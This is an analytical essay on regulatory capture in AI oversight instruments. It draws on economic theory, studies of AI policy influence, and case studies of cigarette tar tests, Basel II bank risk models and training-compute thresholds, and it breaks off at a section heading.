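# Regulatory capture when AI developers design the instruments that govern them

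## Regulatory capture and the instruments used to oversee AI

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, trucking, airlines and banks. In recent years it has become a common charge in arguments over artificial intelligence.

Much of that argument is about lobbying, such as who meets which legislator and who funds which campaign. A less visible part is about instruments. A law may require companies to control dangerous AI models, but someone has to decide which models are dangerous and how to identify them. That requires an instrument, which is any measure, threshold, test, software tool or written standard used to tell whether a company has complied with a rule. The people best placed to write one often work for frontier developers, the companies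 that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies have data and experience that regulators lack, but they also stand to gain or lose a lot of money depending on how the instrument is designed.

### What capture means

The theory of regulatory capture goes back to 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state has a power to coerce that companies lack, so an industry with political power has a reason to use it. Stigler expected industries to seek control over the entry of rivals more often than cash, because cash would attract new companies that would take a share of it. For example, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline since it was created in 1938. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory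 capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but the idea has been closely associated with the article ever since.

One of Stigler's cases concerns a regulatory instrument, the weight limit on trucks. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, and railways used state regulation to fight back against the trucks that were taking their short-haul freight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the train. Weight limits have a legitimate public purpose, since heavy trucks damage roads, but that does not explain why a truck should carry half as much when it competes with a railway. Stigler then compared the states statistically and found that both private interests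 and the condition of the roads had shaped the limits. They were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were better.

Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews the literature that followed, including models in which firms sway a regulator with information or the prospect of a job. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* paraphrases Dal Bó's definition of capture as a process by which regulated firms influence and manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them.

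Carpenter and Moss (2014) think people diagnose capture far too readily, and they propose a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. A diagnosis requires an account of the public interest specific enough to be proved wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused part of the shift. Benefit to the industry proves little by itself, because a good rule can benefit the industry too. They also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common.

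Requiring intent as a condition of capture is awkward for instruments, since an engineer who proposes the metric her own laboratory uses may simply be proposing the one she knows. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes a kind of capture that needs no bad faith and can happen even when officials are determined to resist it. US agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and those who send the comments pay nothing for the agency's time. As the record becomes longer and more technical, groups with little money drop out, until the agency faces one well-informed party and no opposing one.

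Wagner's "information capture" refers mainly to excess information, although it also includes secrecy as another way to raise everyone else's costs. A broader sense of the term suits AI better. It covers capture through a regulator's dependence on facts and methods supplied by the industry. A regulator that cannot see how a company trained its model has too little information, but it depends on the company just as surely as a regulator given more documents than it can read.

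### Rules that are too weak and rules that keep rivals out

People who agree that AI regulation is at risk of capture may fear opposite things. Some fear rules too weak to bind anyone, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Others fear rules that burden rivals more than the companies already established when the rules take effect. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture, and it is the kind Stigler had in mind. Tightening rules to prevent the first kind may worsen the second. A single test can produce both kinds of capture if every large developer passes it without effort and a small one cannot afford to run it.

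Even good laws can create barriers to entry. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's argument, which cites the American requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective. Large firms can bear this requirement far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of business.

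Suppose a law requires every developer of a certain class of models to commission a yearly audit that costs $2 million regardless of company size. A developer with revenue of $4 billion spends 0.05 percent of it on the audit, while one with revenue of $20 million spends 10 percent. If both make a profit of 15 percent before the audit, the large company loses a third of one percent of its profit and the small company loses two thirds of its profit. Now suppose the large company wrote the audit procedure and already follows it, so the law adds only $200,000 to its costs. The small company's burden as a share of revenue then rises from 200 times the large company's to 2,000 times. Exempting small companies would fix this but leave their models without an audit.

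Regulation sometimes favors small firms over large ones. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 percent. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market.

### How an instrument can favour its designer

There are roughly four kinds of instruments for overseeing AI. A measure assigns a number to a model or company, such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A threshold is the value of that number at which legal duties begin. Audit tools, which may be tests or software, produce evidence of whether a company has met its duties. A written standard describes the practice that counts as good enough. Most serious rules need several of these instruments at once, so a designer's interests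 can influence a rule at several points.

What a rule counts determines whom it covers. The rules in Texas and Louisiana counted railway stations. Experts told Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, that companies had tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act by raising its compute thresholds, which would have reduced the number of models that the law treats as advanced.

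What a measure leaves out may matter more than what it includes, because omissions are harder to notice. One expert complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main test of AI ethics, when it covers only a small part of the problem. Another, a researcher in AI ethics, thought that the focus on text and image generation meant uses in policing, surveillance and war went unexamined.

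A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do. They would avoid new compliance costs, and their competitors would have to meet the same standard.

The developer's last advantage is that it can sometimes run the instrument or check its results when others cannot. If a test needs data that only the developer holds, no one else can produce a figure to compare with the developer's. One interviewee compared debating AI companies on technical details to debating strategy with the military, which produces the statistics and knows them better than its critics do.

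### Evidence from AI policy

Wei and colleagues carried out 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. In 15 of the 17, interviewees named agenda-setting as a way the industry influences policy. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control over information in 9. Agenda-setting includes promoting default standards and metrics but also, among other things, talk of an arms race with China, so fewer than 15 interviews may have included complaints about metrics. The interviewers also showed people a table of possible mechanisms and asked which ones mattered, which probably prompted some answers. The researchers found interviewees partly through people they knew, and they approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

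The interviews are more informative about which outcome experts feared. Most worried that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and in one of these an economist dismissed the idea of regulatory entry barriers when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is right for companies training at that scale, since a $2 million audit adds 0.2 percent to the cost of the run. But the same audit would cost a company with revenue of $20 million 10 percent of that revenue, if the rule applied to companies that small. Only one interviewee brought up information overload, the central mechanism in Wagner's theory. Most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, when little such policy existed.

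*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) covers capture more broadly. It lists 27 mechanisms in five categories and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Two of the mechanisms concern instruments: companies setting standards together in a consortium, and a dominant company setting them alone. Neither was among the ten most frequent, which mostly involved public argument and companies flouting or stretching existing law.

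It is hard to know how much weight to give those frequencies. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they dealt with capture, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second, so the results depend heavily on the choice of articles. The labelling was also difficult. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose identical mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs. News coverage is also a poor source of evidence about slanted instruments, since the press seldom reports on the drafting of technical standards.

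Public comments on proposed rules are better documented. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each cited. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. The opposite pattern would be expected if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

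Of 779 commenters, just 38 produced 55 percent of all the citations to a commenter's own material. Ten of the 38 were businesses, 13 were civil society groups, and the rest were universities and trade associations. If self-citation is a warning sign, it applies to some independent bodies as well.

The study is good evidence against one account but weaker evidence about the others. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their citations or whether regulators took any notice. A company that writes "our internal tests show" cites nothing, but a regulator who accepts the claim depends on the company for it. Private meetings leave no comments to study. Together, the three studies suggest that industry influence over AI policy is extensive and that default metrics are a plausible route for it, but none traces a particular instrument from its designer to its effect on a rule. That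 requires examining instruments one at a time.

### Three positions on who should design them

People who otherwise agree on very little share the worry about regulatory capture. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues from the deregulatory side that large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. A slanted rule benefits a few organised companies, while the burden is spread thinly over everyone else. Dickinson would mostly rely on general law, such as liability for harm, and write few rules specific to AI. Birhane and colleagues have a similar fear but want the opposite remedy, independent oversight strong enough to resist the companies. For the instruments used to oversee AI, the worry is that a technical choice few outsiders can contest may introduce a slant without anyone lying. The slant tends to persist because agencies find it slow and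 legally risky to update what they have written, as Dickinson says of technology rules in general.

The argument from expertise is that only developers know enough to design these instruments. An instrument designed without that knowledge also harms the public. A threshold in the wrong place misses dangerous models and catches harmless ones, and officials will waive a test that nobody can run on a real system. Developers see their models before release, as well as the experiments that failed. Wei and colleagues worry about capture but call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical expertise and a clearer view. Their interviewees said company executives make the argument much more bluntly, claiming that only the "builders" understand AI and that anyone who understood it would stop being afraid of it. Dickinson accepts that regulators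 lack the knowledge and takes this as a reason to regulate less.

The third position is that the instruments should be designed by independent builders, who neither sell the models being measured nor depend on companies that do. Wei and colleagues argue for much of this, although their proposals concern general capacity more than the design of instruments. They want technical expertise in government and civil society, rights of access to AI systems, funding from outside the industry, and public computing infrastructure. Wagner would give agency experts an early period to work on a rule, free from litigation and insulated from interested parties. The main idea behind these proposals is that a company can hand over its data and explain its systems without designing the test or deciding what counts as a pass.

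Independence from the industry is hard to achieve, though. Academic researchers often need a company's computing power to study large models. The AI ethics researcher whom Wei and colleagues interviewed once asked a small circle of corporate critics at a conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and a large share had. The problem is worse for private auditors when the companies they audit also choose and pay them. Independence from the industry does not guarantee good judgement either. Carpenter and Moss point out that other interests, such as unions or activists, can also capture regulation. And people who design a test but never bear its cost have little reason to keep that cost low.

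### Four claims inside the reply from expertise

The claim that "only the developers know enough" conflates four claims about what outsiders lack. Any of the four can be true of a given instrument while the others are false, and each gap requires a different remedy.

One claim is that only developers have the records of their training runs and the results from models they have not released. This is often true, but partly because of the companies' own choices. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, at a time when the industry norm was to release certain data. Regulators could test the claim by giving outsiders the data, under a duty of confidence if necessary, and seeing whether they can build a usable instrument.

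A claim that outsiders lack the skill, by contrast, means that they could not do the work even if they had the data. Comparable instruments built outside the companies would count against this claim. So would evidence that governments fail to hire the right people because they pay too little, since the problem would then be a shortage of money, not skill.

The third claim is about money, and it is probably the easiest to grant, since testing large models takes computing power that universities do not have. But this is a reason for public funding or a levy on the companies, not for letting the companies choose the design.

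Practical experience is harder to transfer between organisations. People who run large systems know which procedures staff will still follow under deadline pressure and which figures are easy to fake, but their employers' interests can influence their advice. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing at which experts from a cryptocurrency exchange gave real help but mixed in points that suited the company. If outsiders' instruments keep failing in use for reasons that practitioners could have predicted, then outsiders lack experience they need, and developers should at least try out a draft before it becomes law. That would not settle whether developers should also write the draft.

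### Four questions for each case

Neither the worry nor the reply can be right about every instrument, so each case needs the same examination.

1. **Who built the instrument, and who held the data behind it?** These may be different parties. An outsider who works entirely from a company's figures is less independent than the name on the document suggests.
2. **Whom does it favour, compared with a workable alternative?** Every measure omits something and every rule costs somebody more than somebody else, so a comparison with perfection would convict them all. The alternative has to be one that a regulator could have used at the time.
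3. **Could an outsider have built it, or at least have checked it?** Checking usually takes less than building. Here the four claims about data, skill, money and experience need separate answers.
4. **What corrected it, if anything did?** It might have been a court, a competitor, a researcher who got hold of the data, or the company itself. How long the correction took matters as well, since the rule went on relying on the instrument in the meantime.

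## Cigarette tar tests and bank risk models

Two instruments from older industries have been in use long enough to judge their results. The first is a smoking machine test, designed by a government chemist, that produced the tar figures in American cigarette advertising from 1967. The second is the set of statistical models that large banks built themselves and have used since 2007 to calculate how much of their own money they must put behind their loans. Both understated the risk they were supposed to measure, which benefited the regulated companies.

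### The tar test and its settings

In the 1950s, as evidence grew that smoking causes disease, American cigarette companies sold filtered cigarettes and advertised how little tar they contained. Each company measured tar in its own way, so smokers could not compare the figures. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, persuaded the industry to drop tar claims in 1960. In 1966, after the US Public Health Service concluded that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine were probably less harmful, the commission allowed companies to publish tar figures if they used one standard test and made no health claims alongside them.

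The Commission opened its own laboratory in 1967. *Review of the Federal Trade Commission Method for Determining Cigarette Tar and Nicotine Yield* (Pillsbury, 1996) describes the procedure. A machine with 20 openings took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff from each cigarette once a minute. It stopped when the butt was 23 millimetres long or 3 millimetres longer than the filter's paper overwrap, whichever was longer. A pad caught the particles in the smoke, and technicians weighed the pad and subtracted the water and nicotine to calculate the tar. The official figure was an average over 100 cigarettes of each variety.

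C. L. Ogg, a tobacco chemist at the US Department of Agriculture, published the settings in 1964. He had used a stopwatch to time people smoking on trains and in meetings. One man lit a cigarette, opened his newspaper and never took another puff, while another smoked furiously through an argument. Ogg found no average smoker to copy, so he chose settings that seemed reasonable. He based the butt length on measurements of butts left in hotel and restaurant ashtrays.

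The same puff volume, duration and interval appear in a 1936 article by American Tobacco Company researchers, who called their rate "arbitrarily selected", according to the National Cancer Institute's *The FTC Cigarette Test Method for Determining Tar, Nicotine, and Carbon Monoxide* (1996). Whether Ogg took the settings from that article is unclear. Pillsbury, who helped start the Commission's laboratory, discussed them with Ogg, who mentioned only the stopwatch. An industry origin would prove little, because cigarettes in 1936 had no ventilated filters for the settings to favour. Companies gained their advantage later, by redesigning cigarettes around the unchanged test.

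### How ventilated filters lowered the reading

A manufacturer can lower a tar reading honestly by using less tobacco, and this explains most of the decline in the 1950s. From the late 1960s, manufacturers also put tiny holes in the paper around the filter, so that part of the 35 millilitres the machine draws in each puff is fresh air. If air makes up half the puff, only 17.5 millilitres of smoke comes from the burning tobacco, and the tar reading falls by roughly half.

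People smoke to get a certain amount of nicotine, so when the smoke is thinner, they take bigger or more frequent puffs than the machine does. *Tobacco package health warnings about product manipulations* explains that they also cover some of the holes with their fingers or lips. Suppose a smoker covers enough holes to reduce the air to a quarter of each puff, and draws 47 millilitres instead of the machine's 35. Three quarters of 47 is about 35, so the smoker gets as much smoke from each puff as the machine would draw from a cigarette with no holes, even though the advertised tar has halved.

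Those figures are only an illustration, but measurements taken from smokers' bodies support the point. *Association of cigarette design features with smoker characteristics and risk beliefs* cites American survey data from 2007 to 2012 in which levels of cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, did not differ between smokers of high-tar and low-tar cigarettes.

Manufacturers could also lower machine readings by lengthening the overwrap (tipping paper). The required butt length depended on the overwrap, so a longer one made the machine stop earlier and leave more tobacco unburned. *Cigarette Design Features in Low-, Middle-, and High-Income Countries* lists longer tipping paper among the features that lower readings, although ventilation matters most.

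The sales-weighted average tar reading of American cigarettes fell from 35 milligrams in the early 1950s to about 12 in the mid-1990s. Cigarettes rated at 15 milligrams or less grew from 3.6 percent of the market in 1970 to 44.8 percent in 1980. An expert committee that the National Cancer Institute convened in 1994 concluded that smoking cigarettes with lower readings slightly reduced the risk of cancer but did not reduce the risk of heart disease. A panel that reported in 2001 found no evidence that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health.

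### Four decades to a correction

Competitors exposed the worst case when they complained about Barclay, a Brown & Williamson cigarette that the Commission had rated at 1 milligram of tar in 1981. Air channels along the filter stayed open in the testing machine, but smokers' lips crushed or covered them. In 1983 the Commission withdrew the rating and estimated the true figure at between 3 and 7 milligrams, according to Peeler's *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission*. Brown & Williamson argued in court that smokers compensated with every low-tar brand, so all the ratings were unreliable. The company was largely right, though the argument clearly served its own interests.

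The rivals did not want to apply their complaint to their own products. When the Commission asked in 1983 whether the test should account for compensation, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and American Brands answered that compensation was irrelevant to the test. The American Cancer Society and the American Lung Association wanted research on what smokers actually took in, followed by tests under a range of realistic conditions. Competition had corrected one company's unusual advantage, but the Commission saw no consensus and left the test unchanged, so the companies kept the advantage they all shared.

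In 1987 the Commission closed its laboratory, mainly to save money, and testing passed to a laboratory run by the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India has shown that who chooses and pays a tester can affect the results. Pillsbury, though, inspected the Institute's laboratory without warning and checked its data. Asked in 1994 whether the companies' reported numbers ever differed from the laboratory's, Pillsbury would say only that "they are checked". Even an honest laboratory following the official method would have produced misleading numbers.

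The 1994 committee recommended publishing the range of tar and nicotine that most smokers could expect from each cigarette. The Commission then proposed keeping the old settings and adding a second test with a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds, according to CancerNetwork's *FTC wants new cigarette tests*. Cigarette companies argued for keeping the existing method. Public health agencies also asked the Commission to wait for a broader scientific review, so the industry was not the only cause of the delay.

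The Commission withdrew its guidance in November 2008. It wrote in the Federal Register (2008) that the tar figures were "confusing at best" and likely to mislead smokers who expected less tar from lower-rated brands. The four largest American manufacturers objected. The Commission admitted that it lacked the scientific expertise to design or evaluate a tar test. It did not ban tar figures or replace the test, but companies could no longer suggest that the government endorsed it.

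By then, 27 years had passed since the Surgeon General warned that the readings might seriously understate what smokers took in. The companies had known for longer. In a statement attached to the notice, Commissioner Jon Leibowitz cited tobacco company research from decades earlier indicating that lower readings did not mean less smoke. The companies had never shown this research to the Commission. Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture requires deliberate action by the industry. Withholding the research comes close to meeting that test, but the choice of the original settings would not.

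### The tobacco industry in the international committee

Outside the United States, many governments relied on a similar test from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. CORESTA, a research organisation whose members came mostly from the tobacco industry, did the experiments and drafted the methods, and ISO's tobacco committee usually adopted them with few changes.

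Tobacco companies' internal documents, which litigation made public, describe this openly. A Philip Morris employee estimated in 1993 that the industry made up about 80 percent of the ISO committee, and advised doing the technical work in CORESTA and then having ISO endorse it. At the committee's 1995 meeting, only seven of the 52 people present said they were representing a national standards body. When government laboratories began asking for a say, CORESTA's 1996 minutes included a proposal to invite them in for validation, after CORESTA had settled the method.

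One change to the method shows how much a company can gain by controlling an instrument. From the late 1980s, Philip Morris led an effort to merge the national tests into one. There was a good reason for this, since the same cigarette got different readings in different countries. But European countries were also about to impose a limit of 15 milligrams of tar. Although the Marlboro sold there had not changed, a 1993 company memo reported that it had measured about 15.5 milligrams under the old method and about 14.5 under the new one.

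Health groups could have joined the committee through their national standards bodies, but they underestimated how much the work mattered and mostly stayed away. The industry's influence was partly a result of their absence. Absence is easier to fix than secrecy, but somebody has to pay for outsiders to attend years of technical meetings.

### A replacement test, and the defence of the old one

The World Health Organization's Tobacco Laboratory Network (TobLabNet) develops test methods and is independent in that it doesn't sell cigarettes. It published a procedure for intense machine smoking in 2012, and ISO adopted its own intense-smoking standard in 2018. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* gives the ISO settings as a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds with all the ventilation holes blocked. The machine draws 110 millilitres a minute instead of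 35, and the holes no longer lower the reading.

The new methods have only partly displaced the old ones. *Analysis of nicotine, tar, carbon monoxide, total particulate matter* describes recent tests of cigarettes and bidis (small hand-rolled smokes) from India and Myanmar. The researchers used TobLabNet's procedures for nicotine, carbon monoxide and the carcinogen benzopyrene, but they used an ISO standard for the smoking machine and a CORESTA method for water. The European Union still sets limits on machine-measured tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide, and manufacturers still use ventilation to meet them.

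The old test was defensible when the Commission adopted it. A uniform test could compare brands smoked in the same way, even though no machine could predict what a particular person would inhale. Different laboratories could repeat it, and it ended the confusion of each company using its own method. The court in the Barclay case found that Brown & Williamson had not shown that any better way of comparing health hazards was feasible at the time. Abandoning the test in the 1980s would also have been risky, since some evidence then suggested that falling tar levels had reduced lung cancer deaths.

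The defence weakened as ventilation spread. Because of compensation, most people smoke different brands differently, so a ranking of brands smoked identically is of little use to them. The same machine could have run a second, more intense test of each brand, with a bigger puff and the ventilation holes covered. This would not have described every smoker either, but it would have shown how far a reading depended on open holes. Canadian governments introduced tests of this kind while the American test remained unchanged.

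The argument from expertise is therefore weak in this case. Outsiders lacked the companies' research on compensation, but published studies had revealed the problem by the early 1980s. The Commission lacked scientific skill, but other federal agencies had it. Money was a constraint, and even the 1994 committee thought the industry should keep running and paying for the tests under federal oversight. A public health agency could still have chosen the settings under that arrangement.

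### Why Basel II let banks use their own models

The companies' expertise deserves more weight in banking. A bank lends mostly other people's money, so regulators require it to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses first. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes international capital standards. Its 1988 accord, Basel I, sorted assets into a few broad groups, each with a risk weight, and required capital equal to 8 percent of the weighted amount. Loans to companies had a weight of 100 percent, so lending €100 required €8 of capital whether the borrower was safe or risky. This gave banks a reason to choose riskier borrowers, who paid more interest.

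Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, allowed a bank to replace the fixed weights with its own estimates. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula written by the Basel Committee converts that into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose after a default. Supervisors accepted, in effect, that banks knew their own borrowers best. According to GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, the idea behind the accord was that banks would develop ever better techniques for measuring risk and supervisors would spot-check them.

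German supervisors did more than spot-check banks' risk models. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years and get the model approved before using it to set capital. It then had to validate the model every year and adjust it if the estimates did not match actual defaults. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, which is a lot for any supervisor to examine.

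Suppose a bank lends €10 million without collateral to a company and estimates the probability of default at 0.38 percent, the median estimate in German data. The formula gives a risk weight of about 65 percent, and the bank must hold 8 percent of the weighted amount, about €519,000, in capital. If the bank had estimated 0.49 percent, the weight would have been 73 percent and the capital €585,000. A bank with €100 million of capital could make about €1.93 billion of such loans using the lower estimate, but only €1.71 billion using the higher one. The two estimates differ by just one default a year among roughly 900 borrowers, so no supervisor could detect the difference by looking at a single loan.

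### What German banks reported

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, looked for such errors in the central bank's register of large loans. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, only 45 applied to use their own models, but these made about half of the loans. The banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved the models, which created a natural experiment. A company might have borrowed from two of the 45 banks, with one loan already under the new system and the other not yet. Both banks had to estimate the company's probability of default in the same year, but only the estimate for the loan under the new system affected how much capital the bank needed.

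The default estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not, though the borrowers were no safer overall. Between 2008 and 2012, loans under the new system had an average reported default probability of 1.8 percent, but their actual default rates ranged from 2.1 to 3.0 percent a year. Loans not yet moved to the new system had an average reported probability of 2.6 percent and actual rates of 1.9 to 2.6 percent. Comparing estimates for the same borrower rules out many innocent explanations, and the gap persisted through both a recession and a recovery.

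Behn and colleagues also compared the capital that banks' estimates implied with the capital that actual defaults would have implied. They sorted the loans under the new system into four equal-sized groups. The figures below are for €100 of unsecured lending.

| Reported probability of default | Capital from reported estimates | Capital from actual default rates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €1.90 | €6.10 |
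| 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The gap between estimated and actual default rates is widest for the loans that banks reported as safest, where a small reduction in the estimate also lowers the capital requirement most. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the total requirement for the unsecured lending by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower default probabilities for the same borrower than banks with plenty, which also fits the incentives.

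The evidence is less clear on how far the banks did this knowingly. They charged higher interest on loans under the new system, 8.8 percent on average against 7.9 percent, which suggests that they recognised the risk when setting prices. The researchers had to infer those rates from repayment schedules and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. They also found that banks did not cut their risk estimates for existing loans when these moved to the new system, and that the worst underestimates were for loans made after the reform. One possible explanation, which would not require anyone to have tampered with a model, is that bank staff had less reason to record unfavourable impressions of a new borrower, such as doubts about its management, once doing so raised the capital requirement.

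Large banks gained the most, because only they could afford to build the models and get them approved. A small bank on the standard approach needed €8 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending to a company, while a large bank needed €5.19 at the median estimate. The Basel Committee had intended a slight reduction to compensate for the cost of the models, but the actual reduction was much larger. After the reform, banks using their own models increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the others. A rule meant to make banks safer gave large banks the advantage over smaller rivals that Stigler would have expected.

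### The case for bank models and the floor beneath them

The banks did have real knowledge of their borrowers' risk. Behn and colleagues found that models already approved for setting capital were better at predicting which borrowers would default than models still awaiting approval. But the approved models underestimated how many would default. A model can rank borrowers well by risk and still set every probability of default too low.

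In 2016, the Basel Committee proposed to stop banks using their own models for loans to financial institutions and very large companies. Banks objected that their models were still more accurate than the standard approach, and warned that some borrowers would face higher costs (Alexander, 2016, *Banks reject Basel's IRB data shortage claim*). The concern is reasonable, because a crude rule makes safe loans too expensive and risky ones too cheap. Behn and colleagues did not weigh the harm from too little capital against the benefits of more lending or better-directed credit.

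Regulators kept the models but limited their effect. In 2016 the European Banking Authority began a programme to make banks' estimates more consistent, according to Grant Thornton's *Exploring internal ratings based models survey*. In 2017, ten years after the models came into use in Germany, the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor. When fully in force, the floor keeps a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it must hold, from falling below 72.5 percent of what the standard formula would give.

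With the flat weight of 100 percent for company loans, the floor is €5.80 for every €100. If a bank made only loans from the safest group in the table, its requirement would rise from €1.90 to €5.80, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied. But the floor applies to the bank's total. A bank with half its lending in the safest group and half in the riskiest would need €7.70 on its own estimates. That is already above the floor, so the floor would have no effect, even though actual defaults implied €10.20. The floor also raises the requirement for a bank whose loans really are very safe, which brings back some of the problem that Basel II was meant to solve.

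Banks now have to do both calculations, which adds to their costs, but they still seem to want to use their own models. Of nine firms that Grant Thornton surveyed, three mainly used the standard approach, and two of those were applying to switch.

Banks knew things about their borrowers that supervisors did not, so outsiders would have struggled to build equally good models, but checking the results was much easier. The central bank already required banks to report their loans, and from 2008 it also collected their estimates, so researchers could compare predictions with actual defaults without rebuilding the models. Outsiders could supply the better design that the cigarette test needed, but the bank models needed a comparison with outcomes and a limit that banks could not calculate for themselves.

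### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Companies default often enough to reveal a biased model within a few years, and a blood test can show how much nicotine a smoker absorbs. There is no comparable record for the worst harms that people fear from advanced AI. The closest parallel in banking is lending to very large companies, which almost never default. The Basel Committee proposed that banks stop using their own models for these loans, partly because the loans produced so little data. The same reasoning would count against relying on AI developers' own risk estimates, but it would not provide better estimates.

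The German study also depended on several banks judging the same borrower. An AI developer usually tests its own unreleased model, so there may be no second estimate. Regulators could get one by giving another evaluator access to the model, but no existing register would supply it automatically.

Tobacco companies took years to change the cigarette enough to undermine a fixed test, whereas AI models change substantially within months. An independent builder of AI tests would have to keep revising them, which would require regular access to new models. Developers already have that access, so their advantage is greater than the tobacco companies' was.

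There is evidence that tobacco companies concealed their research, but it would be unfair to assume the same of AI developers. The German banks are a better guide to what can happen without a cover-up, but their regulators had a standard formula to fall back on. No comparable formula exists for the risk of an AI model, so a regulator that wanted to set a minimum for developers' risk estimates would first have to find a basis for it.

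## Training-compute thresholds and company compute accounts

Lawmakers who wanted stricter duties for the most powerful AI models needed a way to identify them, preferably before anyone had released or tested them. Most chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and applied the duties to models above a set threshold. A second instrument appeared in 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic and two outside researchers each described a way to account for how a whole company divides its computing power between research, customers and other uses. Compute is easier to measure than danger, but the companies hold nearly all the records needed to measure it.

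### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N includes only those.

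Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters (4×10^11) on 30 trillion tokens (3×10^13). Pretraining takes 6 × 4×10^11 × 3×10^13 = 7.2×10^25 FLOP, which is below a threshold of 10^26. The developer then uses another 3.5×10^25 FLOP for post-training, all of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards the good attempts. If post-training counts, the total is 1.07×10^26 FLOP and the model is over the threshold.

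A rule that counts post-training compute has to specify what post-training includes. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the developer then trains it on them, which takes about six. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the 3.5×10^25 FLOP, and excluding it brings the model back under the threshold.

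| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 7.2×10^25 | No |
| Pretraining, and training on the attempts | 9.8×10^25 | No |
| Pretraining and all post-training | 1.07×10^26 | Yes |

Developers often throw attempts away, which makes the uncounted share larger.

The other way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format widely used for training. At 40 percent of that speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Outsiders usually can't apply either method with confidence, because developers rarely publish parameter counts, token counts or the number of chips used in a particular run.

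The formula came from company researchers. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) while working at or with OpenAI, and Kaplan and McCandlish later co-founded Anthropic. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and the research group Epoch AI had published its own guide to estimating training compute by 2022. Outsiders could use the method, but only developers had the numbers to put into it.

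### Where the 10^26 and 10^25 lines came from

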